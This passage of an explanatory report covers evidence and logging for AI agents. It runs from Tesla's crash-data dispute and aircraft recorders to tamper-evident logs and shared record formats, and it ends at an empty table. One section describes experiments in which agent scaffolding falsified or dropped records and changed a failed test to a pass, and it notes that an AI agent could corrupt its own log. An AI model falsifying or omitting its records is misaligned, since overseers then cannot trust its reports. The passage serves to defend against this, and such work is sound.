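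After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla over the mobile network. The file can include camera video and data on what the software detected and planned, and Tesla can turn it into an annotated video. McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, an account based on the trial transcripts. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as is standard for Teslas.

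Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol testified that during the police investigation he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, and that the lawyer said a letter would be enough and told him what to put in it. Electrek, which is openly hostile to Tesla, says the company responded with call logs, entertainment-system data and the owner's manual, but not the snapshot.

In June 2019, Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that a technician copied some data for him but told him it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence that the computer had been running that day. An expert for the plaintiffs explained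 that switching the computer on starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that could have overwritten the snapshot.

Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021 and Angulo in 2022. When they asked for the crash data in 2023, Tesla found video from the front camera and some logs, but no snapshot. Its staff had searched one index for the Autopilot computer's identifier and another for the trip's identifier. They found neither, concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot, and told the plaintiffs so. In May 2024 Tesla told the court that it had no further log data.

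The plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected strongly, and the two sides eventually agreed that he could work from a forensic copy. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

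The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had deliberately hidden the data, and asked the court to hold it liable without a trial on liability. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused in April 2025. In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), she concluded that Tesla had the snapshot all along and negligently failed to find it, but that there wasn't enough evidence of intent. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

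Tesla said it had made a mistake. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called its handling of the data "clumsy". He told the jury that the company would never have hidden the snapshot, since it helped the defence by showing that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

It is still unclear what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete it. Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the original file, with access logs, in May 2025. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data were neither deleted nor corrupted. That could be true of the data recovered from the car even if someone deleted the server copy.

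In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. Tesla asked for the verdict to be thrown out or for a new trial. It argued, among other things, that the evidence about its data handling had prejudiced the jury, since three witnesses had testified about nothing else. Bloom rejected the request in February 2026.

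Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. In July 2026 a coalition of business groups supported Tesla with the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues that the verdict misapplies Florida's product liability law and that the punitive damages are excessive. The missing data aren't among the issues it lists.

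Nobody can say how much the data dispute influenced the jury. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect. Two outside specialists, the engineer Philip Koopman and the lawyer Mike Nelson, instead emphasised Tesla's marketing, its weak driver monitoring and its failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads.

### Why owning the standard record wasn't enough

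The Driver Privacy Act gave McGee the data in his car's event data recorder, but not the snapshot on Tesla's servers. Part 563 also excludes video and audio from its definition of event data, so the camera footage wouldn't have counted as recorder data even if it had been stored in the car.

A longer recording period would not have fixed this, because a standard recorder has no field for what the cameras detected. The plaintiffs' video, made from the snapshot, shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 miles an hour, a car travels those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds, well within the five seconds that a standard recorder covers. The recorder could have helped to establish how fast the car was going and whether McGee braked, but the dispute was largely about what Autopilot had detected and why it didn't warn him.

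The law has therefore settled who owns the small, standard record but left the record of the software's behaviour mostly to the manufacturer. Deployers of AI agents could easily face the same division, because vendors such as Anthropic let customers export tool calls but not the reasoning trace.

Owning the car also does little to protect the data stored inside it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman says a memory card behind the dashboard holds a fuller set of data than Tesla receives, but in a proprietary format that is very hard to extract. Nelson adds that insurers often write off a crashed car and sell it for parts, which in some of his cases ended up all over North America. He advises owners to have the insurer hold the car until someone has worked out what happened.

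Benavides Leon's family got the snapshot mainly because the Highway Patrol, which had no stake in the lawsuit, had kept the computers for five years. This was as much luck as good design, and keeping the computers might not be enough next time. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

The case has two practical lessons for contracts with AI vendors. The first is to keep the confirmations that the other party's system sends back. The confirmation from Tesla's server was still in the car, and it disproved the theory that the car had never sent the file. The wholesaler's software should likewise store the identifier that the vendor's service returns with each response.

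The second is to test retrieval before anything goes wrong. If Tesla's account is true, a company with many skilled engineers told a court in good faith that it had no further data, because two index searches had failed. A promise to keep records for 180 days doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a particular record. Every few months, the wholesaler could choose an old order and ask the vendor to produce the log for it.

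### What happens to an aircraft's recorders

An airliner has two main recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's conversation and other cockpit sounds. The airline owns both, but under US rules it must preserve them after an accident until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, takes custody. Other countries have similar bodies, and an international agreement, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, normally gives charge of the investigation to the country where the accident happened.

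The NTSB, not the airline or the manufacturer, determines what the recorders show. It relies on the companies' engineers for technical help because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but it bars their lawyers and insurers from the investigation. Annex 13 states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

Access to the voice recording is especially restricted. The NTSB may not release the audio, but it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. In a US lawsuit, a party can get the rest only if a judge reviews it privately and decides that the published parts aren't enough for a fair trial. The judge must then limit its use to that case. US law also bars the NTSB's conclusions about an accident from civil lawsuits for damages, but allows its investigators' factual reports to be used.

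The main argument for these limits is that pilots would otherwise speak less freely or resist being recorded. Families of victims can reasonably object that the limits also hide evidence from them. The US compromise is fairly sensible because the judge can still release what a fair trial requires, and most flight data recorder measurements face fewer restrictions.

Cockpit recordings were also too short. US rules required only two hours of sound, after which the recorder overwrote the oldest part. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the plane landed safely, but nobody switched off the recorder in time, so it overwrote the recording of the incident. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft.

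Public custody also works only as well as the authority that holds the data. In January 2020 Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, which left Iran in charge of investigating its own military's mistake. The recorders weren't read until July, in France.

### The proposal for an "ethical black box"

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed bringing this system to robots. Every robot or autonomous system would continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could establish why it had caused an accident. Winfield and Jirotka considered this essential for deciding who was responsible.

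The idea of a black box for robots has developed mostly through research and voluntary standards. In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published a draft open standard for black boxes in social robots. The black box could be a separate device or software, and it would record what the robot sensed, how it moved and what its control system decided. Winfield also chaired the group behind IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. That standard includes accident investigators among the people whose needs designers should consider.

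No general law requires an ethical black box. The logging rules in the EU's AI Act are perhaps the closest equivalent, but they cover only high-risk systems and leave the logs with whoever already controls them. A recorder alone wouldn't reproduce the aviation system, which also needs an investigator with the legal power to take the recorder.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

| Record | Contents | Period covered | Who has it after an incident |
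|---|---|---|---|
| US car recorder | Speed, throttle, braking and similar data | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | The owner or lessee |
| UN recorder for automated driving | When control changed | About six months | Whoever has the car, with access under national law |
| Tesla snapshot | Camera video and the software's data | Around the crash | Tesla, and possibly a recoverable copy in the car |
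| Cockpit voice recorder | Cockpit sound | 2 hours, or 25 on new aircraft | A public investigator |
| AI agent's action record | Instructions, tool calls, results and approvals | The whole task, if logged | Split between several companies |

Agents differ from cars and aircraft mainly because there is usually no single device to take away. An investigator who took the wholesaler's server would still lack the vendor's and the supplier's records of the pump order. A software black box could put more of the evidence in one place, but only if those companies agreed to share their records.

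Agents' mistakes also lack a clear signal, like an airbag deploying, to trigger a recorder to save its data. Nobody noticed the pump order for 19 days, so a recorder that kept only the last 25 hours would have overwritten it about 18 days before anyone looked. Agents therefore need continuous logging and much longer retention than either cars or aircraft.

Privacy is harder to protect in an agent's logs than in a car's crash record. A standard crash record has less text than many emails and contains numbers about one car. An agent that manages an inbox may log thousands of messages, including ones from people who never agreed to use it. The cockpit voice recorder is a closer comparison because it also captures people at work, and its rules are a useful model. A company could record everything but let investigators read only the part that concerns the incident, and a judge could decide whether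 one side needs more.

The ban on using findings in court transfers much less well to AI agents. Air investigators work on a small number of serious accidents, and the lawsuits that follow can draw on wreckage, maintenance files and radar. In a dispute over 180,000 euros' worth of pumps, the logs may be almost the only evidence. If the law reserved them for safety research, neither company could prove its case. It would make more sense to limit public custody to incidents with deaths, large-scale harm or lessons for other users of the same model, and to leave commercial disputes to contracts and courts.

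The easiest part of the car rules for agents to adopt is the small common record that other people's tools can read. For an order, it could contain the time, the agent's identifier, the product, the quantity with its unit, and who chose or approved each of them. That would take only a few hundred bytes, so the wholesaler could send the supplier a copy with every order. The record wouldn't explain why the model requested 4,000 pumps, though.

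## Making changes to the record detectable

If the wholesaler sends the supplier a short record with every order, the supplier has its own copy of the quantity. But it doesn't receive the rest of the wholesaler's log, including the approval and the unit conversion, and somebody with administrator rights could edit those entries after the pumps arrived. Hashes can make such edits detectable without the wholesaler having to give the supplier the log. How well they work depends mostly on who controls the signing keys and whether anyone outside the wholesaler received a hash before the dispute began.

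### Hashing and chaining the entries

Suppose the wholesaler's log has four entries for the order of 1 March:

1. The buyer tells the agent to restock the pump.
2. The model requests 400.
3. The wholesaler's software sends an order for 4,000.
4. The supplier's system replies "order accepted".

In this version of the case, the wholesaler's own software added the zero, so the wholesaler has a reason to change 4,000 to 400 in entry 3 and blame the supplier.

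The simplest protection is to store a hash next to each entry. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any data into 32 bytes. If someone edits an entry, the stored hash no longer matches it. But anyone who can edit the entry can usually replace the hash too, or delete both without leaving a trace.

A hash chain ties the entries together. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking hashes in this way in 1991, as a method of dating documents. The software computes each hash from the entry and the hash before it:

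hᵢ = H(eᵢ ∥ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The hash of entry 4 therefore depends on all four entries. The table shows what a checker finds after someone changes entry 3 and then recomputes the chain from the start. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed hash | Match |
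|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restock the pump | 7a1f | 7a1f | Yes |
| 2. Model requests 400 | c093 | c093 | Yes |
| 3. Order for 4,000, changed to 400 | 5e2b | 91d4 | No |
| 4. "Order accepted" | e8a6 | 20fc | No |

Replacing 5e2b with 91d4 wouldn't be enough, because entry 4 would still fail. The editor would have to recompute every later hash, which a computer can do quickly, and the resulting chain would be consistent. The edit can therefore be detected only if someone else has a copy of one of the hashes it changed. If the supplier already has e8a6, the wholesaler can't practically produce a log that contains an order for 400 and still ends in e8a6.

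Checking a record against its hash also requires exactly the same bytes. "4,000" and "4000" have different hashes, so a harmless change of format can look like tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a prototype logger for agents, avoids this by writing every entry in one fixed binary format.

A chain can survive the deletion of personal data if it covers a hash of the content instead of the content itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026), for example, describes a log that clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their rows.

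### Signatures and who has the key

Mixing a secret key into each hash is one way to stop an editor from recomputing the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on ten-entry logs against five kinds of tampering, including edits, deletions and forged hashes, 100 times each. The check detected all 500 attempts.

However, the test covered only an attacker without the key. In a dispute over custody, the company that holds the key is often the suspect. The supplier would also need the key to check the hashes, which would let it forge them.

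A digital signature solves the second problem by using two keys. The wholesaler signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But the wholesaler can still rebuild the chain with 400 in it and sign the new version. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that combines signatures, timestamps and hash trees for agents' records. It acknowledges that anyone who has the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

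Someone other than the log's holder can sign it. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes this arrangement for the activity logs of AWS accounts. Every hour, AWS creates and signs a file containing a hash of each log file from the past hour and the signature of the previous hourly file. The customer stores all the files but can't forge AWS's signatures, because AWS has the private key.

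AWS delivers the logs and the signed files to the same storage location, so a customer who controls that location could delete both. The gap would show that records were missing, but not what they contained. The signatures are also little help in a dispute with AWS itself.

Signing also has to start early. Nian and colleagues point out that a late signature, like a late deposit, can't establish that nobody changed the log beforehand.

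### Timestamps and deposited hashes

A timestamp service is a simple kind of hash-only custodian. Under the usual standard, RFC 3161, the wholesaler sends the service a hash, such as e8a6, and the service returns a signed token containing the hash and the time.

A token proves that the data existed by a certain time, but it doesn't prove that there was only one version. A dishonest operator could timestamp one log showing a quantity of 400 and another showing 4,000 on the same day, and later produce whichever suited it. That is unlikely in the pump case, because nobody knew on 1 March that the quantity would matter. Numbering the deposits and sending each one to the other party straight away would make a second version of the same deposit easy to spot.

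Entries written since the last deposit can still be rewritten without detection. With hourly deposits, somebody who wants to alter the record of an order sent at 10:05 has until 11:00. This hardly matters when a mistake stays hidden for 19 days, but when everyone notices it immediately, as with the deletion of PocketOS's database, an employee could change the log before the next deposit. The wholesaler could close most of this gap by making an extra deposit with every large order.

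Bindschaedler and colleagues trigger a deposit after a set number of entries rather than a set time. At one entry per second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill, and changes made before the deposit could go undetected. A purchasing agent that writes 20 entries a day would take five days to fill the same batch, so an agent that writes few entries should also deposit at set intervals. An operator could also delay a deposit deliberately, so someone outside the operator's organization needs to watch for late deposits.

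### Hash trees and proofs of inclusion

A chain is awkward if the supplier wants to check just one entry. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, checking an entry from the middle against the latest hash would require data from about half a million later entries. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, requires far less data.

For the pump order, the software hashes the four entries separately to get a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get the root, the only value it has to deposit.

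To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the wholesaler gives the supplier the entry plus two hashes, d and ab. The supplier then does three things:

1. It hashes the entry to get c.
2. It combines c with d to get cd.
3. It combines ab with cd and compares the result with the deposited root.

If the wholesaler has changed 4,000 to 400, the result won't match. The supplier doesn't see the other entries, but it could guess what entry 4 says and test the guess against d. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing prevents this.

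Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of four entries needs two hashes, and one for a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20. At 32 bytes per hash, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) set out exact rules for Merkle trees in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. They wrote the rules for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, but they note that the method would work for other data. One rule is to put one byte in front of a log entry before hashing it, and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes. Otherwise someone could pass off two joined hashes as a log entry.

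### Proving that a log has only grown

The supplier may also want to know that the log it sees in April still contains every entry it had on 1 March, unchanged. A consistency proof can show this without revealing the entries.

Suppose the log had four entries on the evening of 1 March and six a day later. The new root is a hash of the old root joined with the combined hash of entries 5 and 6. The supplier saved the old root, so the wholesaler only has to send the combined hash. The supplier joins the two, hashes them and compares the result with the new root. If the wholesaler had altered or removed any of the first four entries, the result would not match.

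For most log lengths, the proof needs more hashes than it does for four and six. According to Laurie and colleagues, it never needs more than log₂ n, rounded up, plus one, where n is the number of entries. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the limit is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

But a custodian could keep two logs, showing the supplier one with an order for 4,000 and an investigator another with an order for 400. Each log would grow properly and pass every check. Laurie and colleagues admit that their checks don't detect a log that presents different versions to different people, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

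Observers can catch this by comparing roots. If the supplier and the investigator have different roots for the same log at the same length, the custodian has shown them different versions. As Zhang notes, this takes at least two independent observers. More are better, because to avoid detection the custodian has to show the same version to everyone who might compare roots. For the pump order, the wholesaler could email each day's root to the supplier and to its own insurer, and an investigator could later ask both for the roots they received.

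### How each custodian could cheat

| Custody | Possible attack | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler has the log and the signing key | It changes 4,000 to 400, rebuilds the chain and signs again | A hash that an outsider already has |
| The same, with hourly deposits | It changes entries made since the last deposit, up to an hour's worth | An extra deposit with each large order |
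| The wholesaler has the log, but another company signs it | It deletes the log or refuses to produce it | The signed files reveal a deletion, but only a copy elsewhere restores the contents |
| The vendor has the log and the signing key | It rewrites the model's request | Roots that the customer saved |
| A third party has the full log | It shows different versions to different people | The parties compare roots |
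| A third party has only hashes | It issues a backdated receipt to help the wholesaler | A deposit with a second, unrelated service |

The first row deserves the most attention because a buyer may think it solves the problem. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, which still require outsiders to trust the operator if the operator runs them.

Ready-made tools often do less than this. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tracing tools for agents in June 2026 and found that none made its stored traces tamper-evident. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that none produced a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Repeating the examination with another vendor's model gave the same result. Deployers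 should therefore expect to add outside deposits themselves.

### Levels of protection and what they cost

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection from 0 to 3. At level 0, people can change entries undetected. A level 1 log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder its entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

The scale helps rule out unprotected logs, but it leaves out who has the key and whether an outsider has any of the hashes. A level 3 log that the wholesaler itself signs is easier to falsify than a level 2 log whose latest hash goes to the supplier every day.

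To show that level 3 is practical, Nian and colleagues used Aegis, which some of them developed. It intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against rules and writes signed, chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users wouldn't notice these delays because a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

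The 8.3 milliseconds cover a network round trip, a scan of the call's arguments and the policy check, so they are a poor measure of the delay that tamper-evidence alone adds. Bindschaedler and colleagues came closer to isolating that delay by adding one layer of protection at a time to a simulated log of 10,000 tool calls. They repeated the timing test 30 times. In a separate test, they tampered with the log at ten positions.

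| Protection | Median time per entry | Edits detected | Alternative logs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 microseconds | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chain and hash tree | 48.8 microseconds | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chain, tree and outside deposit | 47.6 microseconds | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The full system took about 27 microseconds longer per entry than plain logging, and each entry grew from 272 to 512 bytes. Preparing a deposit, which happened after every hundredth entry, took about 30 milliseconds, but software can do this in the background. Delays were also very small in a replay of five real coding sessions, though these had only 38 entries in total.

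The detection results are more useful for choosing a custodian. The chain did not reveal an edit to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. For the same reason, someone can cut off the end of a chained log without detection. The developer's post *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* suggests a closing marker for each run, which would make a missing ending visible.

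In the edit tests, the attacker left the later hashes unchanged, as a careless intruder might. The last column covers a test closer to what a custodian with both the log and the keys could do, in which a second recorder produced complete alternative logs from the same starting point. The chain and the tree detected none of the ten alternatives, because each was internally consistent. Comparing them with the deposited roots exposed all ten. The design made this result nearly certain, since different logs have different roots, but it shows that the deposited roots are the layer that matters against a dishonest custodian.

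### Blockchain or timestamp service

Bindschaedler and colleagues deposit their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so no single company can easily rewrite it. They measured the computing work for 100 deposits on a test network and projected the fees. The table gives the cost for 100,000 log entries at one entry per second.

| Entries per deposit | Time open to rewriting | Fees on Ethereum | Fees on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
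|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At the same assumed prices, hourly deposits would cost the wholesaler about $20 a year on the cheaper network and about $60,000 on Ethereum itself. These figures are rough because fees fluctuate, but cost is no longer a strong argument against using a blockchain.

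The main argument for using a blockchain is that the parties don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. Anyone who has the log entry and its proof can check them against the public ledger, even if the wholesaler has gone out of business. With a timestamp service, the supplier has to trust the service to be honest and to protect its signing key.

This advantage is real but smaller than it looks. A checker still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the wholesaler, and Bindschaedler and colleagues rely on the operator to publish that separately. Otherwise the wholesaler could deposit roots of different logs from different accounts. The ledger contains only roots, so someone still has to keep the log and produce it. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain works better, but they report no tests of a timestamp service or any other method without a blockchain.

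The wholesaler and the supplier already have a contract, so they can easily name a timestamp service in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamp service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler for parties like these. Using two unrelated services would also protect them if one is dishonest or loses control of its key. A blockchain makes more sense if the agent deals with many strangers, especially in different countries, who would never agree on a service beforehand.

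### Entries that were false or missing from the start

Hashes can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software left nothing out, even when combined with signatures, timestamps or hash trees.

Zhao and colleagues prove the second limit by comparing two possible histories. Suppose the wholesaler claims that a manager approved every large order in March. In one history the claim is true, and in the other the software also sent one large order without approval and never logged it. The log, its signatures and its deposited hashes are identical in both. Any method that relies only on them must produce the same result both times, so it can't reliably confirm the claim.

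A single unapproved order disproves the claim that every order was approved, provided the approval system's own log is complete. Confirming the claim is harder because it also requires the suppliers' order books, which would reveal any order missing from the log.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Aider, a coding agent. They gave it a hash chain and then made its scaffolding write false records. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

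Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejected some of the model's replies, for instance when one contained several tool calls, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the logs looked wrong. The researchers noticed only because they had a second log outside the agent's software, which recorded the traffic to and from the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed.

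They also tested whether this second log could expose deliberate changes. Using rules fixed in advance, they compared it with 66 altered records and detected 64 of the alterations. Their check for added or changed text produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The records came from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so results could differ for a purchasing agent.

Detection also depended on where the second log captured events. In a harder experiment, the scaffolding changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before the model saw it. The log of the model's traffic therefore contained the false result. The log of the programs that had run still contained the failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the software test had failed.

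An AI agent, like any software or person with access to its log, can cause false or missing entries. Entries therefore have to be recorded at a point the agent can't access. For the pump order, the server that logs each outgoing order should also deposit the hash before anyone in the purchasing team can edit the entry.

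## Joining records kept by different parties

Even if nobody has altered a log, an investigator has to establish which entries in the wholesaler's and supplier's logs describe the same order, and then put them in sequence. Whether the investigator can do this depends on which identifiers each company stores, how it names agents and users, how accurate its clock is and what its fields mean. Each company normally settles these details for its own convenience.

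### Identifying the task, the agent and the user

The simplest way to connect entries is for every company to store the same task identifier. In the architecture Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed at the IETF, each message carries a trace identifier for the whole task and a reference to the event that led to the message. Each company copies both into its own log. The trace identifier groups the entries, and the references put them in causal order without relying on anyone's clock. The supplier's entry for the pump order would point back to the wholesaler's entry for sending it, which would point to the model's request.

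The chain of records breaks if one company doesn't pass the identifier on. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has a field for a conversation identifier, but its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* calls for filling it in only when the identifier is readily available. Home-made identifiers have problems too. A feature request for the website software Drupal, *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, describes agent logs in which undocumented prefixes marked the thread. Every tool that displayed the logs had to interpret the prefixes itself, and the developers added a new prefix that no existing tool could read. Two companies without a written agreement would probably have similar problems.

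A record should also name the agent that acted and the person it acted for in separate fields, as Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records do. But the vendor may identify the purchasing agent by an API key while the wholesaler uses a name and the supplier uses a customer account, so somebody has to keep a dated list of which labels refer to the same agent.

Shared identifiers weaken privacy because they reveal to each supplier that an order belongs to a larger task, roughly how large that task is and who else took part. The draft suggests using a different identifier for each outside service. Only the wholesaler could then match them, so it should deposit its list of matching identifiers along with its log.

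### When one agent delegates to another

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To work out which agent went wrong, the user needs to know what each one asked the next to do.

The draft has a separate record for each handover of authority. The record identifies the agent that gave the authority and the one that received it, and states what the second agent may do and until when. Later records list everyone in the chain, and nobody may remove or reorder the earlier names. This list is only a claim by whoever wrote it, so the proof is a signed chain inside the access token, the credential that the agent presents to a service. Tokens are short-lived and software usually discards them, so the supplier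 should keep the signed contents after the token expires.

Other formats cover delegation less well. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, requires the delegating agent to log the other agent's identifier and a hash of the task description. When work splits into parallel sessions, the record must also refer to the new session, but the draft doesn't define a field for that reference. Practice is also immature. The second *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents' risks, but describes work on multi-agent systems as ongoing research.

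### Clocks and the meaning of fields

A clock error of a few seconds can make a reply appear to come before its request. Sharif's draft sensibly recommends synchronising clocks, monitoring their drift and comparing logged times with those that outside tools return. It also requires that times within a session never go backwards, and a checker must report any violation as a critical integrity error. But if somebody corrects a fast clock during a session, the next correctly timed entry can have an earlier time than the previous one, and the log will then fail the check. Companies should therefore log clock corrections as events.

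Two logs can also use the same word for different things. "Quantity" might count single pumps in one log and boxes of ten in the other. In Sharif's format, the outcome "success" means that the agent had permission to proceed when the entry was written before the action, but that the action was completed when the entry was written afterwards. A separate field distinguishes the two. Anyone who merged the logs without that field could count orders that the agent never placed.

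Field names also change between versions. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI replaced the field that identifies the model's provider, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing software on version 1.36 or earlier should keep using its old version by default. Two programs that follow the rules can therefore store the same fact under different names. An investigator can easily match the names if each log includes the version of its format.

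### The main formats and who backs them

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless somebody updates or replaces it. It becomes a standard only after the IETF reviews and approves it. Sharif, who is at a company called CyberSecAI, wrote this draft alone. Its first page gives "Standards Track" as its intended status, but that is only Sharif's aim. The IETF's page for the first version, submitted in March, lists no intended status. A vendor that follows this draft and advertises compliance with an "IETF standard" is misleading its customers.

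The draft also contains mistakes that a wider review would probably catch. It describes ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard still in preparation, as covering "AI system lifecycle processes". The August revision still says that the EU's AI Act fully applies from 2 August 2026, although the EU had postponed the logging duties in July. The draft's most serious weakness for a dispute is that it stores a tool's arguments only as a hash. To find out whether the quantity was 400 or 4,000, an investigator who knew every other argument exactly could compute the hash with each number and see which matched. Otherwise, the investigator would have to get the quantity from a separate system.

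Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft has the better design for joining records, but its field names are placeholders. Its sample record of an action contains the service and the operation but no arguments, so a pump order recorded that way would not include the quantity either.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are closer to everyday use but still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August. The conventions describe how software ran, which helps engineers find faults, but they don't establish who authorised an action. Operators also often keep only a sample of the traces to save money, so the pump order could easily be missing.

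The international bodies ISO and IEC have the most formal process. The final draft of their standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers requirements for logging events in AI systems and an information model to support them. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, wrote in June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. The catalogue entry for the European version (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025) gives a publication date of June 2027. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft European standard EN 18229-1, which is meant to support the AI Act, refers to ISO/IEC 24970. The ISO/IEC standard could therefore become important for high-risk systems, but its stated scope doesn't mention joining logs from different companies.

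Payment protocols join the parties' records through the transaction. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out rules for purchases by agents. The seller signs a description of the purchase, called a checkout. The buyer's side signs a mandate, an authorisation that contains the checkout's hash, and the seller returns a receipt that refers to the mandate. A second mandate covers the payment. A user who won't be present signs limits in advance. The seller's software must check the purchase against the limits on what the agent may buy, and the company that provides the payment credential must check it against the limits on payment, such as a budget. A budget of 20,000 euros would have required that company to refuse payment for the 4,000 pumps.

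Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its login standards, and Mastercard contributed a related system called Verifiable Intent. The alliance says its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications from both. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without coordination, protocols will diverge in how they represent consent and its limits.

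| Format | Backer | Status in 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Two authors, at Ericsson and Fraunhofer SIT | Individual draft, expires March 2027 | Final field names and formats |
| Agent Audit Trail | One author, at CyberSecAI | Individual draft, expires February 2027 | Readable arguments; a task identifier shared between companies |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | An open-source project | In development, no official release by 21 August | Proof of authority; protection against edits |
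| ISO/IEC 24970 | ISO and IEC | Final draft in June | Joining companies' logs isn't in its stated scope |
| AP2 | Google, now with the FIDO Alliance | Version 0.2 | Delegation between agents; how long to keep records and how to retrieve them |

A contract that requires only "standard logs" would therefore specify very little. The wholesaler and the supplier should name a format and its version, and list the fields that both will store.

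### Reconciling three logs of the pump order

Suppose the wholesaler and the supplier had agreed on shared identifiers and a simplified form of AP2's receipts. The wholesaler's software signs each order as it leaves, and the supplier returns a signed receipt with the order's hash. For 1 March, the three logs contain these entries:

| Log | Time | Entry | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
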